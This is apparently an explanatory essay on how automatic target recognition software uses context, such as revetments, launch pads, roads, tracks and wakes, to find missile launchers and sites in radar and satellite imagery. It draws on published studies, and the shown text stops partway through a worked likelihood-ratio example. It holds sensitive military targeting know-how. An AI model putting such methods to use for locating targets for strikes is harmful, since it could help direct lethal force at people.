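# Context as evidence and as shortcut in automatic target recognition

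## What a target recognizer decides and what counts as context

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds objects of military interest in sensor data and assigns each a class, such as "truck" or "tank". Its main attraction is speed. Ratches (2011), a US Army scientist, reported in *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* that an operator working with such software can acquire targets about ten times faster than an operator alone. Some recognizers act without a person, as in a missile seeker closing on its target. Others mark a spot on a screen and leave the judgement to the operator, which Ratches calls aided target recognition. Both work largely from images, which almost always show the target's surroundings too, such as ground, roads, walls and other vehicles. Those surroundings often help the software reach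 the right answer, but sometimes lead it to a wrong one.

Suppose an aircraft's radar image shows a three-sided bank of earth beside a country road, with a bright smear inside it about as long as a heavy truck. The bank is a revetment, a wall of earth or concrete that protects a parked vehicle, aircraft or launcher. The smear is too blurred to show wheels, a turret or a missile. An experienced analyst would probably call it a military vehicle anyway, and in some regions might even call it a transporter erector launcher (TEL), a vehicle that carries, raises and fires missiles.

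When a vehicle in a revetment appears only as a smear, very little of the evidence for its identity comes from the smear itself. It seems reasonable for a recognizer to infer "military vehicle" from the revetment, since people rarely build earth walls around civilian vehicles. The revetment is much weaker evidence for "transporter erector launcher" (TEL), because armies also put tanks, fuel trucks and radar vans behind earth walls, and sometimes leave a wreck or a decoy there.

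### From image to label

A recognizer reaches its label in steps. In the generic design that Ratches describes, the software cleans up the image, picks out candidate regions, then measures features of each region and compares them with templates or stored models of targets. Detection separates targets from everything else. Classification might separate tracked vehicles from wheeled ones, and identification an M1 tank from a T-72. Ratches puts recognition, which separates trucks from tanks, between those two, and adds "fingerprinting" after identification to pick out one particular vehicle, such as the one whose crew planted a bomb. In 2011, performance was much worse on the finer decisions than on detection. Designers are most tempted to use context where appearance isn't enough, but an earth wall like the revetment helps least with finer questions such as which kind of military vehicle is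 present.

A major problem at the detection step is clutter, which in radar means returns from the ground and from objects that are not targets. In infrared and ordinary camera work, the word also means distracting background. Ratches treats false alarms from clutter as the main operational limit on ATR, bad enough that operators switch the system off, and dangerous because firing at a false target gives away the shooter's position. What counts as clutter depends on the target, so a scene that is easy for a vehicle detector may be very hard for one that looks for people.

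Background affects a recognizer's output even when nobody has decided to use it. Ratches describes tests in which one algorithm had similar detection rates on real and simulated scenes but very different false-alarm rates. The suggested explanation was that the real and simulated backgrounds contained different things that the algorithm could mistake for targets.

Much of the published work on ATR uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image of the ground from a moving platform and, unlike an ordinary camera, works at night and through cloud. A camera is cheaper and smaller, and does not reveal its position by transmitting. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) describes MSTAR, the standard public collection of SAR images. It consists of chips, small images each cut out around one candidate object, which measure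 128 by 128 pixels at a resolution of one foot. A tank seven metres long and three and a half wide would cover roughly 260 of those 16,384 pixels, under 2 percent. Most of the rest is ground, so a network that receives the whole chip receives mostly context, whatever its designer intended.

### What context is and when it helps

In ATR, context means everything the recognizer can use about an object other than the object's own appearance, including terrain, nearby objects and map data. A cue is one specific piece of context, such as the revetment. Definitions vary in the wider computer vision literature. *Context in object detection* (Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 240 papers and sorts context into three levels. Prior knowledge is what one knows before looking, for example that the picture shows a city street, where lions are rare. Local context is the object's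 immediate surroundings, and global context is the wider image. For the smear by the road, the revetment and any wheel tracks leading into it are local, the road network and a row of similar revetments are global, and a report that a missile brigade is based nearby is prior knowledge. Jamali and colleagues also count the object's own parts as local context. For a target recognizer it is better to keep those separate, because otherwise one cannot tell how much of a label came from the vehicle and how much from its surroundings.

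Context can come from outside the image. Ratches suggests that a tank's computer could use an acoustic sensor left in the field to confirm that an object it has just marked is another tank.

Context matters most when the object is small. At a resolution of three metres, a launcher twelve metres long and three wide covers about four pixels by one, which is too few to show a missile tube. Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019), in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, measured the effect in people. Online volunteers saw either a whole photograph or only the box around an object for a fifth of a second, then typed a word for the object at a marked spot. For the smallest objects, 16 to 32 pixels, accuracy with the box alone was 14 percent, and the full scene multiplied it by 4.7. For the largest, 224 to 288 pixels, accuracy with the box alone was 67 percent, and the full scene multiplied it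 by only 1.1. A neural network the team built showed the same pattern, with the full scene multiplying accuracy by 2.5 for the smallest objects and 1.05 for the largest.

Zhang and colleagues also blurred the surroundings while leaving the object sharp. Mild blur did not hurt the volunteers' performance, and the benefit of context disappeared only when the blur was heavy. This is encouraging for radar, where a revetment several times the size of the vehicle may still be recognizable when the vehicle is not. But the objects were everyday items photographed mostly in their usual settings, so the gain shows how much surroundings help when they match the object. By contrast, their paper opens with examples of well-known networks mislabeling objects in unfamiliar settings.

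### How much a cue should change the odds

"The revetment makes a TEL more likely" is true and not much use. How much more likely? The rule for answering is Bayes' theorem, and Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, gave it to fellow CIA analysts in its handiest form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of one hypothesis against another before considering the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the first hypothesis is true than if the second is. In Zlotnick's example, if troops are twice as likely to deploy to a border when war is imminent as when it is not, the ratio is 2, and news of a deployment doubles the odds of war. Even striking evidence leaves the odds unchanged if its ratio is 1.

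Now for the smear, with invented numbers. Say the area holds one TEL for every 20 other vehicles of that size, and that 60 percent of the TELs stand in revetments but only 6 percent of the other vehicles do. Then:

posterior odds = 1:20 × (60 ÷ 6) = 1:20 × 10 = 1:2  
probability of a TEL = 1 ÷ (1 + 2) = 33 percent

The revetment has raised the probability from about 5 percent to 33 percent, but the vehicle is still probably something else. If the same image came from a region where the army also digs in its fuel trucks and radar vans, so that 30 percent of the other vehicles stand in revetments, the ratio would fall to 2, the odds to 1:10 and the probability to 9 percent.

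The likelihood ratio also depends on the alternative hypothesis. Zlotnick imagines a large country threatening a small neighbour. After weeks of ultimatums and alerts, the only hypotheses left are invasion and extreme pressure just short of invasion. Troops would move to the border under either, so the movement's likelihood ratio is close to 1, even though it looks ominous. Similarly, the revetment is strong evidence for a TEL over a civilian truck, but once the vehicle is known to be military, the revetment may barely help distinguish a TEL from other military vehicles.

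### When a cue becomes a shortcut

Engineers rarely write these ratios into a modern recognizer by hand. A neural network learns its own associations from labelled examples, and it will use any that reduce its errors. The resulting problem is usually called shortcut learning, a name it got from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). A shortcut is a decision rule that scores well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions, such as real use. In target recognition, the typical shortcut is learned from a spurious cue, one that goes with the class in the training data for reasons that do not hold where the system is used.

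In their toy example, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars always sat at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement. When the shapes could appear elsewhere, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to use position instead of shape. Both position and shape separated the two classes in the training images, so nothing in those images indicated that shape was the intended cue, and a test set drawn from the same source could not have exposed the mistake.

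The military version is a parable in which researchers train a network to spot tanks among trees. The network scores perfectly, then fails on new pictures, because the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones, and it has learned to tell the weather apart. Defense One's *Neural nets find niche* (2008) repeated the story but warned that it might be apocryphal. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on Gwern.net, collects versions that attribute the failure to the weather, the time of day or the developing of the film. It found no original source and concluded that the incident probably never happened.

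Geirhos and colleagues cite a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, partly from a metal token that staff placed in the frame, and to use that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia in its predictions. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) produced the effect on purpose. They assigned a JPEG compression setting to each category in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and varied how often the photographs in that category received it. As they strengthened the link between category and compression, the trained network did better on test photographs with the same pattern of compression, but strong links made it worse on the original test photographs. A person looking through the images would hardly have noticed the differences in compression.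 Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf report a similar problem in SAR, where the backgrounds in the MSTAR dataset allow high recognition rates even with the target absent.

Banning spurious cues and keeping the rest is difficult because "spurious" has more than one meaning. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one without a causal link between the two things. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, show why that definition isn't enough to decide which cues to ban. The tides and the brightness of the night both follow the moon, so each helps predict the other even though neither affects the other. Of the 287 machine-learning papers they reviewed, only 12 relied on the causal sense. Far more often, in 126 papers, the complaint was that a correlation would not carry over to new data, and their authors rarely said which new data they meant. Someone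 fielding a target recognizer has to specify this, because the new data will come from a particular theater, the region in which the system is used, with its own terrain, forces and civilian life.

*Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for this kind of failure, offers a more practical criterion. It notes that people also use context, and treats reliance on a cue as harmful only when the cue can trigger the class with no such object in the image. For the scene by the road, that suggests testing the recognizer on the revetment without the vehicle. If it still reports a TEL, the earth walls alone are enough to trigger that class.

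Even that verdict depends on the label. If the label were "prepared launch position", an empty revetment might be a correct answer, and some work on missile sites makes a claim closer to that one. The cause of the link also matters. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates correlations that already exist in the world from those introduced in making a dataset. Crews who dig in their launchers will probably keep doing so while they fear air attack, but if a test range happened to park its only launcher behind a wall, that link shouldn't be expected elsewhere. The place of use matters too, since changing it lowered the probability in the invented example from 33 percent to 9 percent. Finally, the evidence needed depends on the decision. A one-in-three chance of a TEL justifies sending a drone for a closer look, but not firing.

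## Deciding what the label claims: a site, an object or an occupied site

Whether a revetment, or protective earth wall, counts as context depends on the label. Air-defence units often work from prepared sites with launch pads, a ring road and revetments. If the class is "missile site", these features are part of the target, and a recognizer that relies on them is working correctly. If the class is "launcher", they are context, because a launcher is a vehicle that can drive away. If the class is "occupied site", the pads and revetments show that a site exists but not whether it is occupied.

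These claims are easy to confuse because the same image often seems to support all of them. Two University of Missouri studies, published in 2017 and 2020, show how much depends on the choice between them. The networks they used are now dated, but the same problem still arises.

### Why an empty site still counts

The researchers in the 2017 study searched about 90,000 square kilometres of southeast China for surface-to-air missile sites, using optical satellite images with pixels about a metre across. A typical site has four to six launch pads, made of concrete or flattened earth, in a ring or half ring around a command post. The pads often have protective earth walls, and an outer road usually links them so that crews can move launchers around. Many sites also have a raised ramp for a radar vehicle, in the middle of the ring or close by.

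Such a site may have no missiles on a given day. One of the researchers' examples has six pads, with missiles on four and nothing on the radar ramp. Their starting list of sites, from an open-source compilation, distinguished active sites from inactive and historical ones, but they found that a single image was often not enough to tell which was which. Crews move launchers between sites, take them away on exercises and sometimes hide them in nearby buildings, so an active site can look deserted. The researchers therefore accepted any place with several launch areas and related features in a recognizable pattern, whether or not it was in use.

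Empty pads presumably lower the odds that a site is active, but how much depends on how often active sites stand empty, which one photograph can't show.

The researchers also had to choose negative examples, which are images without a missile site. For each site they took four, centred 5 kilometres to the north, south, east and west, to match the land cover so that the network could not use it as a shortcut. That leaves the layout of the site as the obvious thing to learn. Colour added little to accuracy, and the researchers thought it reasonable that shape and layout should matter most.

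But matching by distance probably gave the network little training in telling missile sites from the things that most resemble them. A random spot 5 kilometres from a missile site is usually fields, woods or a village, and only rarely a sewage works or another plant with round structures and a ring road.

The network was still very useful for searching. After training on 94 Chinese sites outside the search area, it examined 19.7 million overlapping chips, and a grouping step reduced its detections to about 2,100 candidate locations. Four people with no experience of image analysis checked the candidates in an average of 42 minutes. Three students with several hundred hours of experience took about 60 hours on average to search the whole area by eye. The two groups were almost equally accurate. The people checking candidates never saw one of the 16 real sites. The network had detected it with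 99.999 percent confidence, but only on a single chip, and the grouping step discarded isolated detections.

Those 42 minutes bought a list of sites. Nobody had established which of them held launchers.

### Finding a site through its parts

Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, searched the same stretch of coast again with a better network. Their new idea was that separate networks could detect a missile site's parts, and that these detections could help confirm or reject each candidate site.

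The process starts with a network that looks for whole sites in chips 299 metres across. The software keeps detections that score at least 0.9, then gives each one extra weight for having others nearby. A neighbour at distance *d* contributes its own score multiplied by

e^(−d/R), with R = 300 metres,

so a neighbour 150 metres away counts for about 61 percent of its score, and one beyond 300 metres for nothing. The software then merges neighbouring detections into clusters. This left 354 candidates, which included all 16 real sites and 338 false alarms.

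Five more networks then process a sharper image of each candidate, with half-metre pixels. One detects empty launch pads and another detects all pads, empty or not. The remaining three detect missiles, TELs, and groups of two or more TELs. Here the software keeps only detections that score at least 0.99 and clusters them within 32 metres. That is about half the usual distance between pads at Chinese sites, so detections on neighbouring pads should stay separate.

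Finally the software summarizes what each network found within 150 metres of the candidate's centre, for example as a count of clusters, and fuses the five summaries into one decision. Cannaday and colleagues tried several ways of doing this. The simplest sets a threshold for each part, such as three TEL clusters, and accepts the candidate if any part passes. The most successful was a small neural network that they trained on known sites elsewhere in China and on places near them without a site. (Combining cues by explicit probabilities is another option, which a later section takes up.)

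| Method | Real sites found, of 16 | False alarms | Share of reports that were real sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site network alone | 16 | 338 | 5% |
| Parts fused, best result that kept every site | 16 | 39 | 29% |
| Parts fused, best F1 score | 15 | 11 | 58% |

The F1 score balances missed targets against false alarms:

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

For the last row, the F1 score is 30 ÷ (30 + 11 + 1), or 71 percent, compared with 9 percent for the site network alone and 45 percent for the version that kept every site. A higher F1 score isn't always a better result, though. When there are only 16 targets in an area the size of Portugal, it may be worth checking 28 more false alarms to avoid missing a target.

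These figures probably overstate performance somewhat, because Cannaday and colleagues tested more than 200 combinations of parts, summaries and fusion methods on the same 16 sites, and the table shows the best ones. Still, a fall from 338 false alarms to 39 is too large to explain by this selection alone.

Most of the benefit seems to have come from the pads. With a simple threshold, the network that looked for pads of any kind found 13 sites with 9 false alarms, for an F1 score of 68 percent. Adding the other four networks raised the score by only three points. Relying on pads is sound for a site label, because the label refers to the pads. A TEL on a pad adds support, but its absence shouldn't disqualify the site.

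### When a launcher detector relies on the pad

For their TEL detector, Cannaday and colleagues at first took negative examples from land near the missile sites but outside their boundaries. The land cover matched, as in 2017, but the positive examples came from missile sites, where TELs generally stand on or beside launch pads, and none of the negative examples was on or beside one. The detector could therefore separate the two groups almost as well by a patch of concrete or a curved earth wall as by the vehicle.

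The chips for this detector were 32 metres square. A twelve-metre launcher would cover about 3.5 percent of a chip, leaving plenty of room for the pad. The precaution that works for the label "missile site" therefore doesn't work for "launcher". Negatives have to match the positives in everything except what is being labelled, so the negatives for a launcher have to include pads with no launcher.

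In a second round of training, Cannaday and colleagues added empty pads and missiles to the TEL detector's negative examples, and empty pads, TELs and TEL groups to the missile detector's. They compared the two rounds by five-fold cross-validation, which trains a network on four fifths of the examples, tests it on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until every fifth has been used for testing.

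The TEL detector's recall, the share of real TELs it found, fell from 99.72 to 97.51 percent. With 2,733 TELs in the data, the number it missed rose from about 8 to about 68. Recall for missiles also fell, from 99.80 to 97.42 percent.

The missile detector also became much worse at helping to find sites after it was retrained more carefully on what a missile is. Cannaday and colleagues ranked the 354 candidates by score and calculated the average position of the 16 real sites, which would be 8.5 in a perfect list. The site network alone gave 62.8. Adding the original missile detector's findings improved this to 43.6, but adding those of the retrained detector worsened it to 79.1.

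Their explanation was that the new negatives amounted to "asking the detector to ignore the background", meaning the launch pad. If so, the original missile detector had partly been a second pad detector. That is useful in a search for sites, since pads are good evidence of a site, but it would be a serious fault in a count of missiles, and the 99.8 percent recall would not have revealed it.

This evidence fits the idea that the detectors had been using the pad, but several other things changed at the same time. The ratio of negatives to positives rose from about one to one to about four to one, and a network trained on more negatives tends to predict negative more often. The new negatives were also harder because they looked more like the targets, and Cannaday and colleagues expected some loss of performance for that reason alone. The missile detector's new negatives included TELs as well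 as pads, so it may have become worse at ranking sites because it stopped responding to TELs, which are good evidence of a site.

The TEL detector's own ranking results, however, suggest that it was not useful mainly because it responded to empty pads. With it, the average position of the real sites was 28.1 before it was retrained to reject empty pads and 28.8 afterwards. If the detector had depended mainly on those responses, retraining should have worsened the average position more.

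The direct test, as with the empty revetment, would have been to run the original TEL detector on empty pads. Cannaday and colleagues reported no such test. A fuller test would use four sets of images:

- launchers on pads
- pads without launchers
- launchers on roads or open ground
- similar ground with neither

A detector that has learned the vehicle should respond to the first and third sets, and one that has learned the pad should respond to the first and second. To rule out the effect of the ratio, the designer could train a comparison network with the same number of negatives, all taken from ordinary countryside.

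The retrained detector rejected 99.37 percent of its negatives, almost exactly the same share as before, even though they now included empty pads. At half-metre resolution, a network can apparently tell a launcher from the pad under it, though recall fell by about two points. Recall could fall much further in an image with three-metre pixels, where the vehicle is a blur, and the designer might then have to use the label "missile site" instead of "launcher".

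The Missouri work continued in a doctoral thesis, *Information fusion for robust detection of scarce features/objects*, which among other things combined several detectors that draw boxes around individual TELs. A box makes the claim easier to check, because an analyst can see whether it surrounds a vehicle or a patch of concrete. But the network may still be using the pad to decide where to draw the box.

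### What vision-language models have changed

In the Missouri studies, the training examples defined the class. With a vision-language model, which takes an image and a written question and replies in words, a phrase can define it instead. Vantor (2026), a satellite imagery company, advertises a detector that finds objects from a typed query. This saves the months of work that go into a training set. But somebody building a training set had to decide whether an empty launch pad counts, while a user can type "missile launcher" without specifying this.

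In *MilChat*, Köksal and Alatan (2025) adapted a small model of this type to missile sites. They began with a public map of surface-to-air missile sites, had an expert check the images, and kept 318 images of 129 sites. They trained the model on 101 of these images and 200 civilian ones. It was first trained to imitate written explanations of what each image showed. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for using a military word about a military image and for avoiding such words about a civilian one. In the final test, it flagged 164 of 203 military images (80.8 percent) and 2 of 100 civilian ones. GPT-4o, a much larger general model, flagged 32 percent of the military images without special training.

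The paper also reports 7.4 percent for a 72-billion-parameter model, but that comparison means little because the same model was used to select the test images. Köksal and Alatan built the test from 15 military images that the model had recognized and 188 that it had missed, and 15 out of 203 is 7.4 percent.

The label in Köksal and Alatan's study is looser than the data might suggest. An answer counted as a detection if it contained "military", "missile" or "silo", so one that called a missile site a military barracks would have passed. The negatives came from the surroundings of cities around the world, with some random displacement to include farmland and empty ground, whereas the missile sites were mostly in secluded places. A model could therefore do fairly well on the test by telling remote land from the outskirts of a city. Their model probably learned more than that, since industrial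 plants and circular fields could fool it, and Köksal and Alatan concluded that it relied heavily on geometric cues. But their test cannot separate the contribution of layout from that of location. Negatives taken 5 kilometres from the missile sites would have helped to do so.

Two false alarms in 100 is also a less impressive rate when the purpose is to search a region. The Missouri researchers divided their search area into about 66,000 image tiles, which would produce some 1,300 false alarms at that rate.

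The wording of the question also affects the result. Köksal and Alatan gave the 72-billion-parameter model all 318 military images and varied only the question. When they asked for an explanation of the image, 101 of the answers mentioned something military. When they asked whether this was a military area, 245 answers were yes, and a multiple-choice question gave 219. They attribute the difference to the hint in the question. Because this comparison counted only military images, it doesn't show how many civilian scenes would also have got a "yes". The exact question is part of the class definition, so changing it after testing changes the recognizer.

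More recent models are good at naming a military place and much worse at locating objects in it. *RRS-10K* (Lai, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 43 vision-language models on 10,738 images of launch sites, airports, radar stations and other military locations in 24 countries. The best scores were 87.85 percent for classifying the scene, 66.74 percent for inferring what a facility was used for, and 49.89 percent for drawing a box around an object described in words. The last score may be inflated, because it came from GPT-5.4, which also wrote the first drafts of the descriptions. Gemini-3-Flash, which was best at classifying scenes, scored zero on the boxes, perhaps partly because it had trouble with the required answer format.

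Lai and colleagues concluded that the models connect the overall scene only weakly to the local evidence in it. Newer models may well do better, but a correct answer of "launch site" does not show that a model can find a launcher, so the two abilities need separate tests.

### Occupancy and status

Claims about whether an object is in use depend more on its surroundings than claims about what it is. In an example from *VICoT-Agent* (2025), an AI system analyses an image of an aircraft carrier at a pier in San Diego. It reads the number 41 on the deck and identifies the ship as the USS Midway. From the aircraft on display, the car park and the visitor ramps, it infers that the ship is a museum and needs no further military surveillance. This is correct, and the label "aircraft carrier" alone, though accurate, would have wrongly suggested a warship in service. But working naval piers also have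 car parks and gangways. The hull number is much better evidence that the ship is a museum, because it identifies one ship whose history anyone can look up.

Sometimes the surroundings are almost enough to decide the label. In *Enhancing Maritime Domain Awareness on Inland Waterways* (2025), a network sorted 37 groups of barges into those under way and those waiting, with F1 scores above 99 percent. The researchers thought it had probably used wakes, the direction of the barges and their distance from infrastructure. The sample is small, but it makes sense that a wake would work well, since a moving vessel produces one and it fades soon after the vessel stops. A launcher parked on a pad has no equivalent cue, because its wheel tracks may remain for weeks after it leaves and the pad may remain for decades.

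Benchmarks can easily miss this difficulty. *A Benchmark for Ultra-High-Resolution Remote Sensing MLLMs* (2025) includes "Occupied", "Empty" and "Not in use / Inactive" among its possible answers, but its instructions limit these questions to objects whose state is visually unambiguous. This is a sensible way to get reliable answers, but it means that a good score is little evidence of how well a model would judge deserted missile sites, where the unit may have left an empty pad that morning or ten years ago.

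Repeated images are a better basis for judging occupancy than a single photograph because they can show how often a site's pads stand empty while the site is in use. *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), a report from the US policy organization SCSP, names two proven military uses of computer vision: detecting changes from a known baseline, and following objects such as launchers and vehicles over time.

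A claim about occupancy also needs a date, because people act on it. According to Defence Industry Europe's *MizarVision publishes AI-processed satellite imagery of U.S. military assets*, a Chinese company released AI-processed images of American bases and ships in 2026, including F-22 fighters at an air base in Israel. Officials at the US Defense Intelligence Agency assessed that Iran's Revolutionary Guard was using the company's data to plan missile and drone attacks. Iran did not need the software to know that the air base existed, so the valuable information was which aircraft were there and when. That information becomes less reliable with every hour after the image is taken.

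### Writing the class definition

A recent method for civilian sites is a useful model. Mondal, Batra and Mall (2026), in *Aperture*, define each of six kinds of industrial facility by its visible parts. They describe each part's appearance, usual position, possible lookalikes and size on the ground. The size matters because a chimney can occupy less than 0.4 percent of an image of a coal plant, so the software zooms in to a suitable scale for each part. It then asks a vision-language model whether the part is visible and takes the probability of "yes" as the part's score. The method needs no training on the facilities, and on images from regions outside the training data it did better than comparable systems that were trained on them.

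The method scores a facility by averaging the scores of its parts, so no single part is essential. This suits "missile site", where some parts are often missing or hidden. The labels "launcher" and "occupied site" must instead require the vehicle, however high the other parts score. Suppose a definition of "occupied missile site" listed six parts, one of them a launcher. With averaging, a deserted site with the other five clearly visible would score 5 ÷ 6, or 83 percent.

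With that change, a workable procedure is:

1. Write the claim as a full sentence that could turn out to be false, with a time in it if the thing can move. "A launcher was on this pad when the satellite took the image" is a claim that someone can check. "Launcher site" is not.
2. List the parts that must be visible, with their size in metres and in pixels at the resolution of the sensor. If a required part covers only a few pixels, choose a broader label.
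3. List separately whatever may raise confidence but can never earn the label by itself.
4. Choose negatives that share everything with the target except the required parts, and add the objects most likely to cause confusion.
5. Decide what the recognizer should report when a required part is hidden or missing. For an empty site that should be "occupancy unknown", since "inactive" is a further claim that needs its own evidence.
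6. Test the definition by removing the required parts and checking that the label goes with them. Mondal and colleagues do something similar to check whether their scores respond to the visual evidence.

For the missile sites, the result might look like this:

| Label | Must be visible | May only add confidence | Negatives to include | Correct report for empty pads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile site | Several launch pads in a recognizable pattern | Launchers, missiles, radar vehicles | Land 5 km away, circular fields, industrial plants | Missile site |
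| Launcher | The vehicle itself | Pads, ring road, revetments | Empty pads, other vehicles on pads | No launcher visible |
| Occupied site | The pads and at least one launcher or missile, in a dated image | Fresh tracks, support vehicles | The same sites when known to be empty | Missile site, occupancy unknown |

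## Sorting cues by why they go with the target

Pads, ring roads and revetments may all raise confidence in the label "launcher", but they are found with launchers for different reasons. Launchers drive along the ring road, whereas a revetment is built to protect a vehicle. Knowing the reason gives an early idea of how, and how soon, a cue will fail.

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, start from an idea of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, that some causal structure lies behind every statistical association. Coincidence aside, either one thing causes the other or something else causes both. For a target and its surroundings this gives four cases, since the "something else" may be a military plan or the way somebody gathered the data. In these diagrams an arrow means "helps to bring about":

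- Trace: vehicle → tracks
- Enabling condition: road → vehicle
- Shared plan: revetment ← plan → launcher
- Collection artifact: field ← data collection → vehicle type

### Traces the target leaves behind

Tracks on soft ground and wakes on water are unusually direct cues, because something had to pass to make them. An analyst can also follow a track to a vehicle hidden under trees.

Tracks are often too faint to see in an ordinary radar image, so analysts compare two images using a technique called coherent change detection. A SAR records the strength of each echo and its phase, the point the returning wave has reached in its cycle. If the radar flies nearly the same path twice and the ground has not moved, the phases agree. Tyres shift soil and stones slightly, so the phases disagree along the track even where brightness has not changed. *SAR and InSAR Change Detection with Quantum Generative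 Models* (2026) still lists vehicle tracks among the changes that phase can reveal when brightness stays the same.

Trees and radar shadows also make the phases disagree, causing false alarms. *Probabilistic three-pass SAR Coherent Change Detection* proposes a third pass, which gives two change images instead of one. Trees and shadows tend to show up in both, while a new track normally shows up in only one, so software can cancel much of the clutter.

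Quach and Chow (2017), in *Scalable Track Detection in SAR CCD Images*, trained a small neural network at Sandia National Laboratories to label each pixel of a change image as track or not. The network has six layers, each drawing on a wider area than the last, up to 127 pixels across, which helps it bridge the gaps that weather and vegetation often leave in a track. They trained it on 60 real change images with hand-marked tracks and 30 with simulated tracks, then tested it on 10 more with simulated tracks. A track pixel counted as found if the network marked a pixel within three pixels of it. The F1 score was 0.988, compared with 0.907 for the best earlier method. In a journal article later that year, *Convolutional networks for vehicle track segmentation*, Quach (2017) reported 0.992, compared with 0.959 for earlier work.

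These are very good scores on an easy version of the problem. Each of the 10 test images contained exactly one simulated tyre track, so the test measured how well the network traces a track when one is present. Most of the ground in a real search has no fresh track, and the test didn't measure how often the network would falsely detect one there. The 0.988 was also calculated at the detection threshold that worked best on those same 10 images.

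A vehicle's tracks remain after it drives off, so they don't show that it is still there. If a track appears between two radar passes a day apart, something drove there within that day. A single photograph can't date the track this way. Belnap and Warren (2002), in *Patton's tracks in the Mojave Desert, USA*, examined Second World War training sites about 55 years after the exercises and could still see the tracks, particularly on desert pavement, a natural surface layer of stones. They expected the pavement to take centuries to recover.

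Wakes are much more current cues. Somero, Basovich and Paterson simulated a naval ship's wake in *Structure and Persistence of Ship Wakes and the Role of Langmuir-Type Circulations* (2018). Most of the disturbance dies away within several ship lengths, but radar can sometimes show streaks tens of kilometres behind the ship. For a ship moving at 10 metres per second, the far end of a 20-kilometre wake is about 33 minutes old.

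The long streaks need waves, which interact with currents from the ship to form slow circulations. These gather natural surface films into bands, which look dark because the film damps the small ripples that reflect radar. In the simulations, the currents did not persist in calm water, and the equations suggest they would also fade when the waves run across the ship's course. A missing long wake is therefore weak evidence that a ship has stopped.

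Traces are also weak evidence of who made them. *Detection of Ship Wakes in SAR Imagery Using Cauchy Regularisation* (2020) describes a typical ship wake as a dark central streak, two bright arms close to it, and two outer arms within 19.5 degrees on either side. A detector can look for these lines behind a ferry as well as a frigate. Vehicle tracks are a little more informative because their width and spacing may distinguish a motorcycle from a truck, but farmers and foresters also drive heavy vehicles.

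### Conditions that let the target be there

A ship needs water, and a heavy launcher needs a road or firm ground. Conditions like these are most useful when they are missing. An object in the middle of a deep lake is almost certainly not a truck, and a bright spot on a steep, roadless slope is unlikely to be a missile launcher.

The presence of roads is much less informative, because they carry every kind of traffic. In *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets*, a study by the US research organization RAND, Vick, Moore and colleagues (2002) considered how to find mobile missile launchers in China. They expected millions of civilian vehicles to confuse the sensors. Wide-area radars at the time could detect moving vehicles but had little ability to separate military from civilian ones.

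Their proposal used roads to decide where to look, not as evidence that a vehicle was a missile launcher. A radar would monitor the roads continuously, and ATR software would discard every vehicle without the dimensions of a launcher. A more detailed radar image of each remaining vehicle would allow a second round of filtering, and a human controller would examine the vehicles that were left.

An enabling condition can change within hours or last for a century. Heavy rain can turn a firm field into mud overnight, a hard frost can make a marsh passable, and an air strike can destroy a bridge that the recognizer's map still shows. Most roads and coastlines barely change during a war, although the traffic along them changes.

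### Things that one plan placed together

Some cues appear with a target because people planned the two together. Examples are the revetment around a launcher, a radar vehicle parked among the launchers that depend on it, and the regular spacing of a column on the march. Neither the revetment nor the launcher causes the other, so the link lasts only as long as people keep following the plan.

Military habits can change quickly. Vick and colleagues describe how, as US air forces became better at destroying large units in the open, their opponents began moving in smaller formations and hiding among civilian traffic, in towns and in woods. In Kosovo, Serbian forces entered villages in small groups at night, then dispersed into the woods or mixed with civilians. A recognizer that relied on seeing armoured columns would have missed much of this movement. Because these forces changed their habits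 to avoid being found, a formation cue that works well may stop working sooner.

The parts of a plan also last for different lengths of time. An earth wall can remain for decades after the unit that built it has left. An escorting radar vehicle normally leaves with the unit. The vehicle is therefore better evidence that the unit is still there, provided the recognizer has identified the radar correctly.

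### Pairs that the data collection made

Suppose the staff of a test range park all the tanks in one field and all the trucks in another for convenience. Grass texture then goes with vehicle type, and a network will probably learn to rely on it. This link can fail in images from anywhere else, and testing on images from the same range will not reveal the problem.

In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) say that the MSTAR radar collection has this problem and that background "contains no information about the target classes". In *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2023) also call background irrelevant to recognition and propose a way to suppress it.

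### Does background carry information or not?

Work on contextual detection treats a target's surroundings as evidence. In *Contextual information in SAR target detection*, Blacknell (2001) assumes that military vehicles often travel in groups and are more likely to be in fields close to hedges and woodland edges, where they have cover. His detector raises or lowers the prior probability of a target accordingly.

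The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they consider different populations. Li et al. and Dong et al. compare types of vehicle that test staff placed on open ground. The crews were not hiding, so any link between background and vehicle type in those images comes from how they were collected. Blacknell asks whether a vehicle is present at all, and his population is the whole countryside in which an army might be operating, most of which contains no vehicle.

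Some invented numbers show how both can be right. Suppose 60 percent of an army's tanks and 60 percent of its armoured personnel carriers park within 20 metres of a hedge or wood, and that such strips make up 10 percent of the land. Then:

likelihood ratio, military vehicle against empty ground = 60 ÷ 10 = 6  
likelihood ratio, tank against personnel carrier = 60 ÷ 60 = 1

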